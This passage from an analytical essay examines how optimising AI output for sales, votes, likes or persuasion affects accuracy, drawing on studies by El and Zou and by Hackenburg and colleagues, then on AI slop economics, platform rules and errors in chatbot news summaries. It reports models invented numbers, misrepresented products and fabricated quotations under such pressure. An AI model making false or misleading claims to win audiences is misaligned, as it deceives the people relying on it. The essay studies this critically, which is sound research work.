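For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs results from different models or training methods. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. In the election claim, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation comes from Qwen.

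### What the checks measured

This study counts a message as "disinformation" if GPT-4o finds any number or quantitative claim in it that wasn't in the source. El and Zou's example is a real error. An article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, and a post written by Qwen or Llama after text feedback said 80. But a post that correctly gave Roger Federer's age would also count as disinformation if the article hadn't mentioned it, and a post that blamed the wrong group for the bombing would not count.

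The sales example has a similar problem. After text feedback, a pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. El and Zou call this a fabrication. It may well be, but many watch cases are silicone, and nobody seems to have checked this one. The checks therefore measure whether claims can be traced to the source material more than whether they are true.

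El and Zou checked GPT-4o's judgements against human labels on 20 messages for each type of problem. GPT-4o and the human labels agreed on 18 of the 20 for both disinformation checks and for misrepresentation. That is respectable, but 20 messages are too few to reveal an error rate of one or two per cent, which could distort the original figure of 17 posts in a thousand.

El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation in sales again rose for both models under both training methods, although the numbers of messages were small. Populist language in the election task, such as promises to "take back" the country, also rose. The rate of invented numbers did not change on average in the election task. On social media, Qwen's rate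 rose by 77.4% with text feedback but fell by 11.9% with rejection fine-tuning, and Llama's fell with both.

The untrained models indicate how much these rates vary by chance. The rate of disinformation in untrained Qwen's posts was 1.66% in the first set of tests and 2.70% in the second. For untrained Llama, the rates were 7.78% and 5.86%. A difference of about two points can apparently arise without any training, so Llama's improvement might be chance. Qwen's rate after text feedback was 4.79% with both audiences, which is harder to attribute to chance.

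El and Zou tested with real people only for sales, not for elections or social media. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its result with simulated customers. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

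### Did the false claims win the contests?

Most of Qwen's advantage must have come from something other than invented numbers, such as a livelier tone. Training added about 31 posts with invented numbers per thousand. Even if all of these posts beat their rivals, around half would have won anyway, so the inventions could account for only about 16 of Qwen's 75 extra wins per thousand.

The human shoppers would also have seen few misrepresentations, only one or two in 49 pitches at Llama's rate of 2.60%. The training made the pitches more appealing mainly through wording that GPT-4o classified as honest.

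One plausible explanation is that audiences like specific details, true or false. In the Quetta example, the untrained model's post gave no casualty figures. After rejection fine-tuning the post gave the correct figures, and after text feedback it gave a wrong one. A model that learns to include more figures will sometimes get them wrong, even if the mistakes don't make its posts more appealing. Accuracy would then fall as a by-product of the competition. This would still harm readers, but it would be easier to fix than if falsehoods themselves attracted audiences, because a developer could remove the errors without losing much of the appeal.

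### Persuasion and accuracy

Much larger experiments on political persuasion give the by-product explanation more support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a preprint later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities had 76,977 British adults talk with language models. The study covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model set up to change their mind, and rated it again. Conversations averaged nine minutes.

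The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or listening before arguing. The most successful instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness that the researchers could attribute to those conditions. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, never added more than one point.

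The team checked the claims by having a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 of them from 0 to 100. It rated 81% above the midpoint, which the team counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their scores correlated closely with the model's (0.84, where 1 is perfect). Those 198 messages all came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is less informative about the other models.

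The instruction to use facts made some models considerably less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. If the counts were exactly 25 and ten, a listener would have heard about 15 accurate claims instead of eight, and about ten inaccurate claims instead of two.

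Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. Like El and Zou, they had a model imitate the conversations that had worked best, in this case about 9,000. Separately, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. The table shows the effects of these methods on open models, along with two other comparisons from the study, all in percentage points.

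| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make information up | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

Choosing replies for persuasiveness made the models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, as the third premise predicts. Imitation, which resembles El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, made them more accurate, possibly because some of the conversations they copied came from stronger models. So training on winning examples doesn't always lower accuracy, and the effect depends partly on their source.

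The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is the largest in the table but the hardest to interpret. OpenAI changed the model's later training between August and March, and outsiders don't know how. The company may not have been trying to make it more persuasive.

The last row shows a direct test of whether falsehood persuades. When the researchers told Llama to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell a little and its persuasiveness didn't improve. Across all conditions, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims had an additional effect on persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The errors probably occur because a model that has to produce 25 facts about rail nationalisation runs out of facts it can state reliably.

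The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on their combination of features, contained 22 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had between five and six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

### Newer models and human experts

Those models are now more than a year old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders, including professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

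The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached on how it argued.

Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If accuracy helped persuade people, the number of accurate claims should be the better predictor. With only 13 groups, the gap between the two percentages is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the earlier study.

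The follow-up also weakens the idea that persuasive AI must be inaccurate. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A developer can evidently build a model that persuades people with mostly true claims. Someone who talks to such a model instead of a careless campaigner might end up better informed.

These effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again after a median of ten months, the average shift from talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect. The researchers didn't test people who talk to chatbots every week, and the effect on them may be different.

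### Persuasion and engagement are different targets

Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or does, and engagement is the attention they give. A message has to hold someone's attention before it can convince them, so the two are related. But one person can be persuaded in two minutes and close the app, while another spends an hour arguing under a post they think is nonsense. Training a model for engagement would reward the second outcome over the first, and training it to persuade would do the reverse.

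In the 2026 experiments, an AI with limits on length and speed held people's attention about as well as one without them, with conversations averaging 6.4 and 6.5 turns. But the unlimited AI changed opinions by 4.2 points more, so longer conversations can't explain its advantage.

This limits what the persuasion studies can prove about social media. A nine-minute conversation full of statistics may change minds, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that many people would volunteer for one outside a paid survey. On a feed, a dense list of facts might get less attention than a photograph of a dog. El and Zou's social media task is closer to measuring engagement, since the simulated users chose which post to like. In that task, the effect on invented numbers differed between the models.

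Systems can target clicks, likes or changed opinions, all of which can be recorded without anyone knowing whether the content was true. Whether accuracy suffers depends on what else the audience responds to.

### Clickbait and quality

The best argument for rewarding engagement is that readers respond to quality. A well-reported article can attract readers, but so can a misleading headline on the same article. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) presents a mathematical model of creators who can use both quality and clickbait. The model isn't specific to AI, but it describes the competition that AI-generated content enters.

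In the simplest version, each post has an amount of quality, *q*, and an amount of trickery, *g*, such as a sensational headline. Both attract engagement, but readers like the first and dislike the second:

- engagement = *q* + *g*
- cost to the creator = *q* + *γg*
- value to the reader = *q* − *g*/*t* + *α*

Here *γ* is the cost of trickery relative to quality, and it lies between 0 and 1, so trickery is always cheaper. The reader's tolerance for trickery is *t*, and *α* is the value of a basic post that has neither quality nor tricks. The platform excludes posts whose value to the reader is below zero, because the reader would skip them, and shows whichever remaining post would get the most engagement. Being shown is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator spends more than 1.

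In this model, creators can get engagement with less effort through clickbait than through quality, so they use as much clickbait as readers will tolerate. To use more, they have to add quality to keep readers. Higher-quality posts therefore tend to have more clickbait, as when a good article has an awful headline.

Suppose *t* and *α* are both 1, so the reader tolerates trickery up to *q* + 1. If tricks cost nothing, a creator with a budget of 1 can spend it all on quality, giving *q* = 1 and *g* = 2. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the same budget buys only *q* = 1/3 and *g* = 4/3. Raising the cost of clickbait lowers the quality of the best post because the creator still needs clickbait to compete and has less left for reporting. Immorlica and colleagues prove that average quality also falls, provided all readers have the same tolerance.

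Whether rewarding engagement raises quality depends on the alternative. If the platform picked posts at random, creators in this example would have no reason to make any effort, and quality would be zero. Rewarding engagement improves on that, but the reader doesn't benefit, because creators add quality only to get readers to tolerate more trickery. The post with *q* = 1 and *g* = 2 is worth 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 to the reader, while the effortless post is worth 1.

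If the platform could reward quality directly, the result would be at least as good, and strictly better unless tricks took no effort. The difference can be much greater when readers vary in what they tolerate, because each creator may aim at one group of readers, and a small audience doesn't justify much effort. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with *N* groups in which rewarding engagement produces average quality of at most 1/*N*, compared with 2/3 when the platform rewards quality. With ten groups, that is at most 0.1, compared with 0.67. In some such cases, rewarding quality even produces more engagement, so a platform that cared only about advertising revenue might still prefer it. But platforms can count clicks much more easily than they can measure quality.

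The researchers looked for the predicted link between quality and trickery in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They measured trickery by a tweet's anger and quality by its number of likes. In the feeds that Twitter had ranked by engagement, angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13. But likes are themselves an engagement signal, so the finding may show only that people like angry tweets, and it gives the theory little support.

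Generative AI can produce sensational headlines with almost no effort. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, making such tricks easier could, surprisingly, improve quality. But they assume that readers can judge a post perfectly before choosing it, which is reasonable for clickbait and much less so for false claims. Readers can skip a post with a sensational headline if they dislike that style, but they can't avoid invented death tolls in the same way, because an invented number looks just like a real one.

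If readers couldn't see the tricks at all, they would have no reason to demand quality in return for tolerating them. Tricks would then produce more engagement per pound spent than quality would, so creators would put all their effort into tricks. Competition would reward creators for these hidden faults, even though it discourages faults that readers can see.

### The conditions under which accuracy falls

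Much therefore depends on how well people notice falsehoods, and in the 2026 persuasion experiments they hardly noticed them. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had lied or made things up. These ratings barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is strong evidence for the second premise, at least for political claims that people hear in a chat and don't look up.

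If accurate and inaccurate claims are equally popular with such an audience, selecting the popular ones leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. Accuracy falls when something popular, such as specific detail or a large number of claims, also tends to bring errors. Selection then produces more errors, and nothing in the audience's response reduces them. That would explain why accuracy fell in some of these experiments and not in others.

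El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the facts, but this wasn't enough, partly because the training rewarded whichever posts won and the simulated users chose the winners without seeing the facts. An invented number therefore didn't lose a post any votes. A developer who wants accuracy has to make errors count against a message when winners are selected, for example by checking each candidate post against the source article and discarding any that adds to it. Baidu's penalties for misleading adverts do something similar. El and Zou suggest using their checks this way during training, but warn that a model could still misbehave in ways the checks don't cover.

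There is less evidence for the third premise. Hackenburg and colleagues' open models lost about two points of accuracy when a reward model chose their replies. In El and Zou's main results, accuracy was also lower with text feedback for both models in sales and elections, but only for Qwen on social media. The proper test would be to increase the pressure step by step over many rounds and see whether accuracy kept falling, but neither study did this. El and Zou trained each model with a single pass through the winning examples.

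Real audiences may also punish some errors later. A customer who buys the "silicone" watch case will know what it is made of when it arrives, and can return it or leave a bad review. A seller would use some of that information by training on completed sales minus returns, but not by training on clicks. A reader in Christchurch who sees the wrong death toll for a bombing in Quetta will probably never find out, so the penalty has to come from someone who compares the post with the original report.

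## How feeds and payments select AI-generated content

In late 2025, a 17-year-old schoolboy in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, was making videos on his phone with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Weedon and colleagues describe how his motivational clips failed, so he tried a man turning into a snake, a rain of whales, lions attacking pedestrians in Paris and a dragon piercing the clouds. In early December he switched to fake breaking news, starting with an invented coup in Benin. He then made the same kind of video about France, and it got more than 12 million views on Facebook.

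El and Zou trained their models on winning posts so that the models would write more like those posts. The boy got a similar result without changing Sora 2, because he learned what worked himself. The first premise, that people's reactions select AI systems or their outputs, can therefore be true even if no developer trains on clicks or likes.

### Selection without training

A creator generates many videos, and the platform's recommender system shows each one to some users. If they watch or react, the system shows it to more people. The platform or an advertiser pays for the attention, and the creator makes more videos like the successful ones. This works much like best-of-*N* selection, except that users do the scoring and the unsuccessful videos stay online.

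According to Weedon and colleagues, organised spammers post large amounts of edgy material that breaks no rules, wait to see which of it the algorithm rewards, and then put their resources into that niche. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) calls this "brute force attacking the algorithms", a phrase from the news site 404 Media.

If any video had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going viral, a creator who posted once a week would have about a 5% chance of at least one hit in a year. A creator who posted ten videos a day would have a 97% chance, even though the videos were no better. These odds are invented, but they illustrate why cheap production matters when nobody can predict what will succeed.

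Copying a hit is a separate step from selecting it, and it doesn't always work. If the first video went viral by luck, copies of it will do no better than other videos. Selection changes what a creator makes only when the hit succeeded because of something the copies can share, such as a breaking-news format.

AI-generated content can become more common even if feeds don't favour it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) points out that platforms reward watch time, clicks and shares regardless of how the content was made. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated material but says disclosure doesn't limit a video's reach or its eligibility for payment. If a filmed video and a generated one attract the same audience, they can earn the same amount, and the one that cost less to make is more profitable.

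### What counts as slop

The earlier definition of AI slop as low-quality content produced in large volume is easy to apply to AI-generated scenes of whales falling from the sky, but harder to apply to other cases.

A director who spends eight months on a short film and uses AI only to generate the storms isn't making slop, because the film is made carefully and isn't mass-produced. Some viewers will still call it slop because they dislike all AI-generated images. A man who films himself reacting to forty clips a day isn't making slop either, because he uses no AI. But his videos may crowd a feed as badly as slop does, and there is no reason for ranking software to treat them differently from slop.

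Absurd clips that people enjoy are the hardest to judge. Italian Brainrot, a meme genre that spread on TikTok in early 2025, features characters such as Ballerina Cappuccina, a dancer with a coffee cup for a head. People made many of these clips quickly with AI tools, and others remixed them, partly as a parody of slop. Whether the clips are low-quality is a matter of taste. They make no factual claims, so they can hardly make anyone's beliefs less accurate, though they take up space in the feed.

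Weedon and colleagues cite research by Shaib and others in which professional editors judged what was slop. The judgements were subjective but consistently reflected how useful, accurate and well written a text was. Existing software couldn't reliably reproduce them, which is a problem for platforms that want to remove slop automatically.

AI-generated content that doesn't look like slop may be more troubling for information quality. Sleepless Historian, a YouTube channel, publishes AI-narrated history videos that run for three hours or more. One about how medieval peasants survived cold nights had 2.3 million views before a journalist noticed the narrator glitching mid-sentence. Pete Kelly, who also makes history videos, complained that a rival can now do in a day what used to take six months, and that the results are inaccurate. Kelly has an obvious interest in saying so, but a viewer who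 wants to know how peasants kept warm is much more likely to be misled by a smooth three-hour narration than by obvious slop such as a dancing coffee cup.

### What a view is worth

The fake coup earned the boy €7. Other creators have reported earning much more, and the differences help explain what people choose to make. The table combines figures from Weedon and colleagues' *After One-Click Video* (2026) and 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*. The first and last rates are reported income divided by reported views.

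| Source of income | Reported total | Per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Fake French coup on Facebook | €7 for 12 million views | about 0.06 euro cents |
| TikTok's 2020 creator fund, one creator | not given | 2.5 US cents, down from 5 |
| YouTube adverts, viewers in Pakistan | not given | about $1 |
| YouTube adverts, viewers in the US | not given | $5 to $7 |
| AI-made supplement advert on TikTok | $67,420 for 1.3 million views | about $52 |

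These figures come from different platforms and years, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. The YouTube rates are what advertisers pay, and creators receive only part of that. The boy's payment may have been so low because Facebook's payment schemes have long excluded dozens of countries. Creators in those countries advise one another to use software that makes an account appear to come from Europe or North America. Advertisers also pay several times as much to reach American viewers as Pakistani ones, so a teenager in Ouagadougou has a financial reason to make videos for Americans.

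The coup video was worth more to its creator as an advertisement than for the income from its views. His Facebook page grew past 279,000 followers, helped by the French president's public complaint about the video, and he began selling lessons in AI video at about €10 an hour. At least five people contacted him about lessons in the following week. One hour of teaching would have earned him more than 12 million views did. The AI newsreader in one of his earlier fake news videos had announced the WhatsApp number for lessons.

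Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology in Australia, found a similar business when they interviewed people who make AI videos for social media. A man they call Xiaonan had lost his job at an internet company and was running six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers. He told over a thousand viewers of a live tutorial that he had earned more than US$5,500 from TikTok in one month. He also sells classes and access to a group where he shares his best prompts, so the claim helped advertise them. His students included housewives, college students and people without jobs.

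One creator told the researchers that the work had "almost zero cost". Suppose AI tools cost $60 a month and a creator posts ten videos a day, or 300 a month. Each video then costs 20 cents. If one video earns $300 and the rest earn nothing, the creator still makes a $240 profit that month. A creator who spends $50 filming each video would need one in six to earn $300 to break even. Xiaonan says his method earns money from a "productivity gap" between people who use AI and people who don't.

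That calculation leaves out the creator's time. At ten minutes per video, the creator earns $240 for 50 hours of work, or $4.80 an hour. If real earnings are similar, they would help explain why successful creators move into teaching.

Competition can also reduce the payment per view. In 2020, TikTok set up a fixed fund of $200 million for American creators and divided it by share of views. One well-known creator's rate fell by half as more creators joined. The fund's successor requires creators to have at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand slop. Creators can meet that requirement with one viral video or a hundred videos with a thousand views each, which suits people who can produce a lot.

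Some creators take videos that are already popular on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, add AI translation or narration, and post them on TikTok for viewers in other countries. Users in China have in effect already tested the videos. Tang and Wikström found that many of them had clumsy dubbing and subtitles full of errors but still got hundreds of thousands or even millions of views, so mistranslation evidently didn't stop the feed from spreading them.

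### Advertising on commission

The supplement advert in the table earned about $52 per thousand views because its maker received a commission on sales. Harry Chang, a creator in New Zealand, explained on YouTube how he made it. He copied the script from another TikTok account and changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the product. Then he used AI to generate two Black women, gave one of them a synthetic voice, and had her promise a clean liver. The $67,420 figure is his own claim, made in a video promoting his method.

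Chang was selling for the supplement brand Rosabella. A job advert connected with the brand was for someone to produce ten AI videos a day from preset scripts, using "proven formulas". Chang also advised making the generated speakers look old when the customers are old, reasoning that people consider old people wise. 404 Media reported in July 2026 that a rival, Humann, was suing the firm behind Rosabella over hundreds of TikTok videos and adverts. Many of them allegedly featured AI-generated "doctors" who oversold the products. The firm replied that Humann had not shown that the firm induced or contributed to what the creators did.

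Selecting videos by sales improves accuracy only when buyers can judge what they bought. Sales can be a safer signal than clicks for something like a watch case, but someone who takes beetroot powder can't tell whether it works, and may feel better for an unrelated reason.

This kind of selling predates generative AI. Media Matters, an American media-monitoring group, reported in 2021 on accounts that promoted weight-loss supplements with stock photos of doctors. Generative AI lets the seller choose the doctor's age, accent and words, and make another version the same day. The video doesn't have to be about health. 404 Media's *AI Generated Pro North Korean TikToks Are Also Bizarre Ads for Supplements* describes slideshows about North Korea that promoted an anti-ageing pill. TikTok deleted the first account the reporter asked about, but several days later he found another posting the same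 kind of material, including a video with more than 3 million views.

### Feeds made entirely of generated video

Meta and OpenAI have both tried feeds of only AI-generated video. Meta launched Vibes in September 2025 inside its Meta AI app. Users browse short clips, generate their own or remix someone else's, and can post the results to Instagram and Facebook. OpenAI's Sora app offered a similar feed built around the company's own video generator.

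In March 2026, six months after releasing Sora, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Sora's user count had peaked at about a million and then fallen below 500,000, while the app cost OpenAI roughly $1 million a day, or more than $2 a day for each remaining user. A three-year, $1 billion partnership with Disney ended with the app.

Vibes has lasted longer, and Weedon and colleagues still listed it among current AI feeds in June 2026. *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (Kumari, 2026) reported in February that Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app and planned to try paid subscriptions. Meta said interest was growing but published no usage figures, so nobody outside the company can check that claim.

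They suggest that AI videos do well when mixed with human posts but do poorly on their own. Sora's failure fits that idea, but Sora is only one product, and people may have left for other reasons. The public was already wary of AI, and OpenAI had legal and financial reasons to close the app besides falling demand.

OpenAI's spending may also have subsidised slop on other platforms, including the fake coup, since the boy in Ouagadougou made his videos with Sora 2. If AI companies start charging closer to what generation costs, some low-paying kinds of slop could stop being worth making, even if no platform changes its rules.

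### Should viewers' choices decide?

Platforms can reasonably defend these feeds as showing people what they want. *Facebook AI Slop Has Grown So Dark*, by Tangermann, quotes Jagjit Chawla, a vice president at Facebook, who said in 2025 that the algorithm learns whether a user is interested in a piece of content, which may be AI-generated, and shows them less of it if they signal that it isn't for them. On this view, a company that removed AI-generated dancing coffee cups would be imposing its own taste on people who like them.

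Tangermann objects that someone who watches a video in horror also counts as interested. He has no data on how often that happens, but an audit of Twitter tested more generally whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Because both sets came from the same person at the same time, the comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom the person had chosen to follow.

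Users preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed, but only very slightly (by 0.06 standard deviations). They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations). Across all topics, the algorithm's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and they made readers feel worse about the other side. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with the chronological feed.

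This is good evidence for the second premise, that reactions are an imperfect guide to quality. But participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so the evidence doesn't show that feeds ignore what people want.

Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted also had a drawback. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each feed from the ten tweets the user had rated highest, it became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. However, the rebuilt feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, while a platform has millions to choose from.

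The audit was also limited to a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The feelings it recorded may not have lasted. Experiments by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which ran for up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between parties. The audit also didn't check whether the tweets were true.

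Milli and colleagues collected their tweets when ChatGPT was less than three months old, so their results are essentially about human writing. The results make it plausible that people will watch AI videos they wouldn't have asked for, because the feeds that show these videos respond to much the same kinds of behaviour as Twitter's did. But they can't show that feeds favour AI videos over filmed ones, or that viewers regret watching AI videos. Much of the anger in the audit was about politics, while an AI video of whales raining from the sky isn't political. A comparison with a chronological feed would also be hard to interpret for AI pages, since many people see their videos without following them.

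A direct test would randomly remove AI-generated items from some users' feeds, then measure those users' satisfaction and beliefs. Weedon and colleagues note that finding out what slop displaces requires access to ranking data, which platforms tightly control. Outside researchers would therefore need a platform's cooperation.

Chawla's defence doesn't fit young children well. They rarely type a search, so AI channels reach them through autoplay, and it is hard to say that a three-year-old has chosen a video that started automatically. One such channel, JoJo Funland, has posted up to 50 new videos in a day.

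The defence is also weaker for claims than for entertainment. If a million people enjoy a clip of a cappuccino-headed dancer, that shows it entertains them, but twelve million views of a fake coup video are not evidence that a coup happened. Viewers who believed the video had no reason to tell Facebook they wanted less content like it. Meta refused to take the video down even when the French president's office intervened.

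### What platforms have changed

Platforms have nonetheless begun to restrict AI content, mostly by limiting payment, changing what they recommend or giving users more control.

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' published rules, found that Medium, Pixiv and Reddit ban users from earning money on any AI-generated content. Other platforms let people post it but restrict payment in some cases. According to Weedon and colleagues, YouTube had stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that were clearly mass-producing slop by mid-2025. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, describes the change more narrowly, as a limit on payment for AI copies of other creators' work. X has limited what creators can earn from deepfakes.

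Cutting payment removes one reason to make the material but leaves it online, so a hobbyist can still share a strange video. It doesn't affect other sources of income. If Facebook had refused to pay for the fake coup, the boy would have lost €7 but kept his coaching business. Rosabella's creators earned commissions on sales, so a rule covering only payments for views would not have affected them. TikTok could withhold those commissions because the sales go through its own shop, but that would require a separate rule.

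These rules will probably also cost some people income for work they did themselves, because software identifies slop poorly. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found no platform that lets people appeal specifically against decisions about payment for AI content, and Medium explicitly rules out such appeals.

Changing what feeds recommend goes further, because a video that few people see earns little from adverts, commissions or lessons. Snapchat announced in 2026 that it would stop recommending videos made wholly with AI in Spotlight, its public video feed. That rule is simpler to state than a ban on slop because it doesn't require anyone to judge quality. But it would exclude a careful film made entirely with AI, and creators could try to get around it by adding a few seconds of real footage.

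Pinterest lets users reduce the amount of AI-generated content in their feeds. This fits the argument that viewers should decide better than counting views does, because users state a general preference instead of revealing one reaction at a time. The setting depends on Pinterest recognising AI images and on users finding it. TikTok was considering a similar control that would let people see less AI content but not block it. Such controls may not work well, since *Defective, Amplified, Contested* cites research in which pressing "Not interested", an older control, often seemed to have little effect.

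There is hardly any public evidence on whether these measures work. Weedon and colleagues see YouTube's changes as a sign that modest adjustments can alter creators' incentives, but they give no figures for output or earnings before and after the changes. Hutchinson's survey of eight platforms, published in August 2026, lists new rules and settings but no measured results. A platform could test a payment rule by applying it to a random half of eligible channels and comparing how much each half posted over the next few months. It would also need to check whether creators had simply opened new accounts, as sellers on TikTok appear to do.

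In July 2026, LinkedIn added a button that lets users report a post or comment as "Seems Like AI Slop", according to 404 Media's *AI Slop* index. These reports directly show the company that users disapprove of something, which view counts don't. They could help it find empty comments that would otherwise gain visibility from the irritated replies they attract. But users can't reliably tell whether AI wrote something, and some will press the button because they dislike the author or disagree with the point. Few users would report a well-written false claim if nobody recognised it as false.

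## What is lost when AI restates existing information, and what happens to the sources

Well-written false claims often start as true ones. For example, the wrong death toll for the Quetta bombing first appeared when a language model turned a news article into a post. Chatbots and search engines now restate news on request. They can leave out an important date or caveat, and the newspaper that paid for the reporting may lose a reader. This is mainly relevant to the fourth premise, that AI output reaches many people or displaces better material, because people may read a summary instead of the article it came from.

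### Four ways to restate a report

Suppose a newspaper in Christchurch reports on 3 March that the council found too much lead in the tap water at two of the 14 schools it tested. The council suspects old taps and plans to test again. On 12 March the paper reports that the second test cleared one of the two schools. In April, a parent asks a chatbot whether the water in the city's schools is safe.

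A faithful summary would say that one of the 14 schools still had too much lead on 12 March, and would link to the second report. The parent would lose some detail, but nothing that would change a decision.

Recombination, which draws on several sources at once, is useful when the chatbot puts the test results next to official health advice on lead, but it can also produce a claim that no source made. Full Fact found Gemini doing this in August 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* ("Five AI chatbots put to an accuracy test"). Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 and answered 12,210. Both figures are real and the subtraction is correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer did too.

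Unattributed rewriting keeps the content accurate but omits the source, so the parent can't easily check the answer and the newspaper gets neither credit nor a visit.

Fabrication adds something that no source contained, so it isn't strictly remixing, but a reader can't see the difference. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes a Perplexity answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. The answer quoted a council spokesperson whose words weren't in the cited BBC article or, apparently, anywhere else. It also changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks.

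### How a date or a doubt gets lost

A chatbot with web search answers the parent's question in roughly four steps. The first is retrieval, in which the software turns the question into searches and collects matching pages. The report of 12 March may be missing from those pages, perhaps because the newspaper blocks AI companies' software or because more sites linked to the alarming first report. ChatEurope (2026), a group of European media organisations that runs a news chatbot, found that general questions were more likely to bring up articles from the wrong period. In the EBU's audit, Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

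The system then selects passages to give the model, often only the most relevant ones. If the question is about safety, it may omit a sentence about old taps at the end of an article. Even if the model receives both reports, it may blend them. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, saw assistants combine articles from different dates into a misleading story.

The model then compresses the passages, so "two of the 14 schools it tested" might become "some schools". The ChatEurope team first used the fastest language model available, but its answers left out details from the articles. The team switched to a slower, more capable model and considered the improvement worth the wait.

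Finally, the model restates the material in new words and attaches links. Rewording can change the meaning, for example by turning "suspects" into "found". Spain's RTVE objected to a ChatGPT answer that said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked experience, when the source had suggested that he lacked preparation. Links can also be wrong, independently of the wording. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told Yle's testers that he was still pope and linked to a Wikipedia page about Yle.

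The parent might therefore read that the council found lead in some schools because of old taps. This is close to the original reporting, but it presents a suspicion as a finding and leaves out the second test. Small losses like these add up over several steps. If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of keeping a particular qualification, the qualification would reach the reader only 66% of the time.

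### What audits have found

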